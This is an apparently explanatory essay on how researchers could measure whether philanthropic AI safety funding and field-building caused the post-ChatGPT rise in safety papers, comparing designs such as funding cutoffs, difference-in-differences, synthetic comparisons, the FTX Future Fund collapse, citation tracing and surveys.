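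In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimates that an established scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30 percent, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. A new topic's similarity to the scientist's earlier work mattered much more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity affected the chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did.

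Grants in AI safety are often far smaller. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out about $12.2 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000 each. If it took as much money to get established machine learning researchers to change topics as it does biomedical scientists, grants of this size would hardly affect them. But programmes such as MATS aim at newcomers, who have no laboratory or specialism to give up, so a study of established professors could find almost no effect even if fellowships had a large effect on newcomers.

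The Long-Term Future Fund scores applications, so a researcher with access to its records could compare the later papers of applicants just above and just below its cutoff. The sample would be small. The fund accepted half of the applications that it did not reject at the outset, which implies about 650 decisions. If a fifth of these were close calls, there would be about 65 applicants on each side. If 20 percent of the rejected applicants later had a safety paper at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, about 35 percent of the funded applicants would need to have one for the difference to be statistically significant. The usable sample would be even smaller because the fund also supports work on other risks.

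A second comparison could use the fund's later decision to raise its bar to a level that would have excluded 28 percent of its earlier 2022 grants. Applicants rated between the old and new bars could get money only before the change, while those above the new bar could get it both before and after. If the gap in later publications between these two groups widened after the change, the lost grants would be a likely reason. ChatGPT was released at the same time for both groups, so its release alone shouldn't widen the gap.

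Either study would need to follow applicants for several years. *Study*, a news article by Williams in *The Scientist*, describes research on an early-career award for scientists. Over the following eight years, applicants who scored just below the threshold won half as much grant money as those just above it, partly because they applied for less. A small grant early in a career could therefore have effects that a two-year study would miss.

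Funders could get cleaner evidence of the effect of funding if they chose among borderline applicants by lottery, because the winners and losers would then differ only by chance. However, a lottery held now would not provide direct evidence of why the number of safety papers jumped in 2024.

### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares how much two groups changed:

effect = (funded after − funded before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

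In the invented example below, each group of departments publishes 500 conference papers in each period. One group received safety funding before ChatGPT's release.

| Safety papers | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded departments | 10 of 500 (2%) | 60 of 500 (12%) | 10 points |
| Comparison departments | 5 of 500 (1%) | 35 of 500 (7%) | 6 points |
| **Estimated effect of funding** | | | **4 points** |

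Safety papers became more common everywhere. Based on the comparison departments, their share at the funded departments would have risen by an estimated 4 percentage points without funding, which would account for 20 of the 50 additional papers there.

With many departments and years, researchers would estimate the same quantity by regression:

safety share = department effect + year effect + δ × funded + error

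The department effect accounts for lasting differences between departments, and the year effect accounts for events that affect all departments alike, such as the release of ChatGPT. "Funded" is 1 for a department in the years after its funding began and 0 otherwise. The coefficient δ is the estimated effect of funding.

The estimated effect of funding can depend on whether researchers measure growth in percentage points or as a multiple of the starting share. In the example, the share grew sixfold at the funded departments and sevenfold at the comparison departments, so comparing multiples would suggest that funding slowed growth. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing comparison departments with the same starting share as the funded ones.

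*Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) combined this method with matching. Between 2011 and 2018, the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued 21 calls for research on chosen topics, received 1,234 applications and funded 152 of them. Mancuso and Broström used software to measure how closely the titles and abstracts of each applicant's papers resembled the text of the call. They then matched applicants with researchers in Sweden who had not applied but had similar careers and had been about equally close to the topic in each of the previous five years.

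| Groups compared | Additional movement toward the topic, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All applicants and non-applicants | 0.123 |
| Rejected applicants and non-applicants | 0.116 |
| Winners and rejected applicants | −0.016, not statistically significant |

Rejected applicants moved toward the topic almost as much as applicants in general. Preparing an application may have given them ideas and collaborators that they kept after being rejected. They may also have applied because they were already planning to change direction. Mancuso and Broström (2026) do not claim to have separated these explanations in the published version of *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science*. If the application itself changed people's research, a call for safety proposals could influence hundreds of researchers who received no money, and a study of applicants near the cutoff would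 detect none of this.

The Swedish result differs from Myers's finding that winners moved closer to the topic than losers. Mancuso and Broström had only 152 winning applications, so they could have missed a modest difference. Averaging over the five years after a call would also make a temporary difference look smaller.

Even where grants change what people study, the effect may not last. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions*, matched 10,475 British recipients of grants either for topics the funder had chosen or for researchers' own ideas. Those funded to work on the funder's topics changed their research more, but both groups tended to return to their original interests when the money ran out. If safety researchers behave the same way, one-off grants made in 2022 would explain few of the papers accepted in 2026. A lasting effect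 would have to come from repeated funding or from people who built careers in the subject.

The largest obstacle to a difference-in-differences study of AI safety funding is that funders don't choose departments at random. In 2021 Open Philanthropy made an $11 million, five-year grant to CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI already worked on safety, and Berkeley was strong in machine learning, so its safety output might have grown faster than other universities' after 2022 even without the grant. The study would wrongly attribute any such faster growth to the funding.

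Researchers normally check for this problem by comparing how fast the two groups were changing before the funding began. The Tracker has only 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022, so most departments would have none, and the comparison would be almost useless. Mancuso and Broström's measure would work better because it gives every researcher a score, so it could show a department moving closer to safety topics several years before it published a paper that counted as safety research.

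Departments without safety funding are also increasingly hard to find. An estimate published with *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts AI safety funding in 2024 at $111.2 million, including $10 million from a US National Science Foundation programme and $9.9 million from OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. A study would have to decide whether these two programmes count as field-building. Treating a department with a government safety grant as unfunded would make philanthropic funding look less effective than it was.

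### Spillovers

The calculation above assumes that funding one department does not affect the others. That is unlikely, because researchers read one another's papers, review one another's submissions and change universities. Suppose ChatGPT added 4 points to the safety share at every department, and field-building added another 6 at the funded ones. Suppose field-building also added 2 points at the comparison departments, because researchers there took up problems from the funded work. The total changes are again 10 and 6 points, so the estimate is again 4, although the true effect of field-building at the funded departments was 6.

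estimated effect = effect on funded researchers − spillover to comparison researchers

The comparison group also received some of the treatment, which pushes the estimate toward zero. If field-building had added 6 points in both groups, the estimate would be zero.

The error is larger for the whole field than for the funded departments. In the example, field-building caused 30 additional papers at the funded departments and 10 at the comparison departments, for a total of 40, but the estimate is 20. With nine groups of comparison departments instead of one, the total would be 120 and the estimate would still be 20. Unlinked authors wrote most of the additional safety papers, so a study that ignored spillovers could miss most of field-building's effect.

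Spillovers can also bias the estimate upward. If funded groups attract students who would otherwise have studied safety in the comparison departments, those departments publish fewer safety papers, and the estimated effect includes papers that funding only moved from one department to another.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) dealt with both problems by studying whole research areas instead of individual scientists. Each area combined a disease, a scientific approach and a year. The NIH ranks applications by score and funds them in order until the budget runs out, so how many of an area's borderline applications get funded depends partly on luck. An area with ten applications near the cutoff could expect five grants, so if it got seven, the extra two were a windfall. Azoulay and colleagues used these windfalls to estimate the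 effect of additional funding.

"Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting" found that another $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one patent for every two to three grants. The study followed citations from patents to papers and from papers to grants, whatever the subject. Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, and a study limited to the funded disease would have missed them.

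A version for AI safety would group applications to safety funders by subject, such as interpretability or red-teaming, and identify the subjects that won more borderline grants than expected. It would then count all later papers on each subject, whether or not the researchers were funded. This would capture spillovers within subjects but not between them. The NIH data cover several decades of funding on an enormous scale, whereas luck at the Long-Term Future Fund's cutoff probably moved only small sums between subjects. An estimate for AI safety would therefore be very imprecise.

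### Topics equally exposed to language models

A synthetic comparison uses other research topics to estimate how safety would have grown without dedicated funding. It has three steps:

1. Choose topics that language models affected about as much as safety but that had no funders devoted to them. Candidates include code generation and the handling of long documents.
2. Give each topic a weight, so that the weighted average of their shares follows safety's share as closely as possible before the period under study.
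3. Compare safety with the weighted average afterwards.

For example, suppose three topics receive weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and make up 5, 4 and 2 percent of accepted papers in 2025:

0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 4% + 0.2 × 2% = 4.1%

The Tracker's actual safety share for 2025 was 6.1 percent, so safety would have gained 2 percentage points more than the comparison. To test whether chance could explain that gap, researchers would repeat the calculation for each of the other topics as if it had received the dedicated funding. With 20 other topics, safety would have about a 5 percent chance of showing the largest gap even if funding had no effect.

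The method normally needs several years of data from before the cause began. The Tracker starts in 2019, but field-building in machine learning goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. A mix of topics chosen to match safety's share from 2019 to 2022 would therefore match a share that field-building might already have raised. The comparison could still show whether safety, which already had agendas and trained researchers, grew faster after ChatGPT's release than topics that lacked them.

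The choice of comparison topics could easily decide the result, because some topics in Khanbayov and Kurban's keyword data grew as fast as safety and others much more slowly. Researchers should therefore choose these topics without looking at their growth after 2022, for example by selecting topics in which a similar fraction of papers already concerned language models in 2022.

Every possible comparison topic may have had some special support. Companies have strong commercial reasons to fund research on code generation, so it may have grown faster than safety would have without philanthropy. If so, using it as a comparison would make the effect of field-building look too small. Fairness research, like safety research, deals with AI harms, but it has its own funders and may have lost researchers to safety.

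Brady, Traag and colleagues are using a simpler comparison in *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*. Their data cover more than 10,000 grants from 100 targeted funding programmes and more than 80,000 grants from 70 non-targeted programmes. For each grant, they compare the topics of the lead researcher's papers before and after the award. Researchers change topics even when no funder asks them to, so the team then compares the changes under the two kinds of programme. The initial results, from a 2025 conference abstract, suggest that publications follow targeted funding closely.

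### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, part of the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, opened in February 2022. By mid-2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 on AI worth about $20 million. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund's team resigned the same day. The collapse left some researchers at leading universities without money the fund had promised them, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of Reuters reporting (ABI, 2023).

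The FTX bankruptcy is a promising natural experiment because grantees lost their money for reasons unrelated to their research. But OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later, and the share of safety papers at the three conferences then rose sharply. That rise shows only that the loss of FTX money did not outweigh everything else.

A better test would compare grantees who had received their money before the collapse with those still waiting for it. Both groups saw ChatGPT appear at the same stage of their careers, so their later publications should differ mainly because of the money. This works only if payment dates depended on paperwork. If the fund paid its most promising grantees first, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of funding.

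ChatGPT's release would still complicate the result, because researchers who lost grants in November 2022 were looking for other work just as interest in language models took off. Some who might have left the field in a quieter year may have joined AI companies and continued to publish on safety. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of losing a grant during a boom, which is probably smaller than the effect at other times.

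Other funders' reactions also blurred the difference between the two groups:

- Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees whose money had not arrived. It also invited those who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. Some of the grantees who had been paid therefore behaved as if they had not.
- It later recommended $753,162 for career transitions among affected individuals, according to Open Philanthropy's grant page. That figure leaves out rescue grants to organizations.
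- In *Some comments on recent FTX related events*, Open Philanthropy announced a pause in most new commitments on AI risk and related areas, and said it would become more selective. Part of the reason was a fall in its available capital over the previous year. Researchers who had never applied to FTX therefore faced a harder funding market too.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, spent about $7 million on AI safety in 2022 and about $30 million in 2023, according to two editions of the funding overview. The increase was larger than everything the Future Fund had committed to AI by mid-2022.

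The number of grantees also limits this comparison. Even if all 76 AI grants had gone to people who write conference papers, and half the grants had been unpaid, each group would have only 38 people. If about 30 percent of them later published a safety paper, the rates in the two groups would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

The fund had also begun something closer to a real experiment, assigning people partly at random to one of two roles. More than 100 people received budgets to award as grants, and more than 60 others could only recommend grants. Researchers with the full list could check whether safety papers became more common among the contacts of people who had budgets. However, the fund kept the names private, and the random assignment applied to the people giving money, so its effect on research topics would be faint.

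### Tracing the early agendas

The previous designs need records from funders. Tracing needs only papers, and it can include unlinked authors. Researchers would start with a fixed list of early agendas, such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They would then search the unlinked safety papers for three kinds of connection:

- a direct citation of an agenda
- a citation of a paper that cites one
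- distinctive terms that the agendas introduced or made popular, such as "scalable oversight"

Some connections would appear by chance, because a paper with a long reference list is likely to cite something that cites a famous agenda. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by running the same search on language-model papers about other subjects. If 40 percent of the unlinked safety papers and 10 percent of the other papers had a connection, the difference of 30 percentage points would be specific to safety.

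A connection still would not show that the agenda led to the paper. An author may finish a paper on jailbreaks and then cite *Concrete Problems* because reviewers expect it. Once a term becomes standard, authors may use it for the same reason. Citations, like funding credits, also leave out influence that authors had no reason to record.

A stronger test would use the order of events. Researchers could find authors who cited a safety agenda before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 but had not yet written a safety paper, and match them with authors who had similar careers and language-model experience but had cited no agenda. If field-building prepared people to respond to ChatGPT, the first group should have moved into safety more often in 2023 and 2024. However, people who cite a safety agenda may already be more interested in safety, which would weaken the test.

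Azoulay and colleagues also traced citations, but their causal evidence came from chance differences in which borderline applications the NIH funded. Citation tracing in AI safety would be much more convincing if it used a similar source of chance, for example by comparing citations to papers by applicants who scored just above and just below a funder's cutoff.

### Evaluations and surveys

Funders sometimes judge whether their own grants made a difference. The Future Fund's staff expected that the best of the 25 grants they had found themselves would mostly have been funded elsewhere, and later said their experience was generally consistent with that. Those 25 grants totalled about $73 million, more than half of what the fund had committed. The judgement is informative because it makes the fund's own work look less important. But it rests on the staff's impressions, and only one of the 25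 grants was in AI. The fund planned to review its programme of independent grantmakers more systematically after October 2022, but it collapsed in November 2022.

Surveys can ask researchers what drew them to safety. They are good evidence about facts only the researcher knows, such as which agenda they read first, whether a fellowship introduced them to their supervisor, or whether they had considered the subject before using ChatGPT. Surveys would be most useful for unlinked authors, whose papers contain the least information about outside influence. If 30 percent of authors in a random sample of 200 of the 804 unlinked papers from 2026 gave a particular answer, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. A low response rate could cause a much larger error, since people with strong views about safety may be more likely to reply.

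Surveys are much weaker evidence of what fellows would have done without a programme. Fellows may credit the programme out of gratitude or because they hope for another grant, or they may be sincerely mistaken. In the Swedish study, a winner could have looked back on five years of movement toward the funder's topic and concluded that the grant caused it, although rejected applicants had moved about as far. A survey of only people who completed a programme cannot reveal this error, but asking rejected applicants the same questions and checking their answers against their later papers would help.
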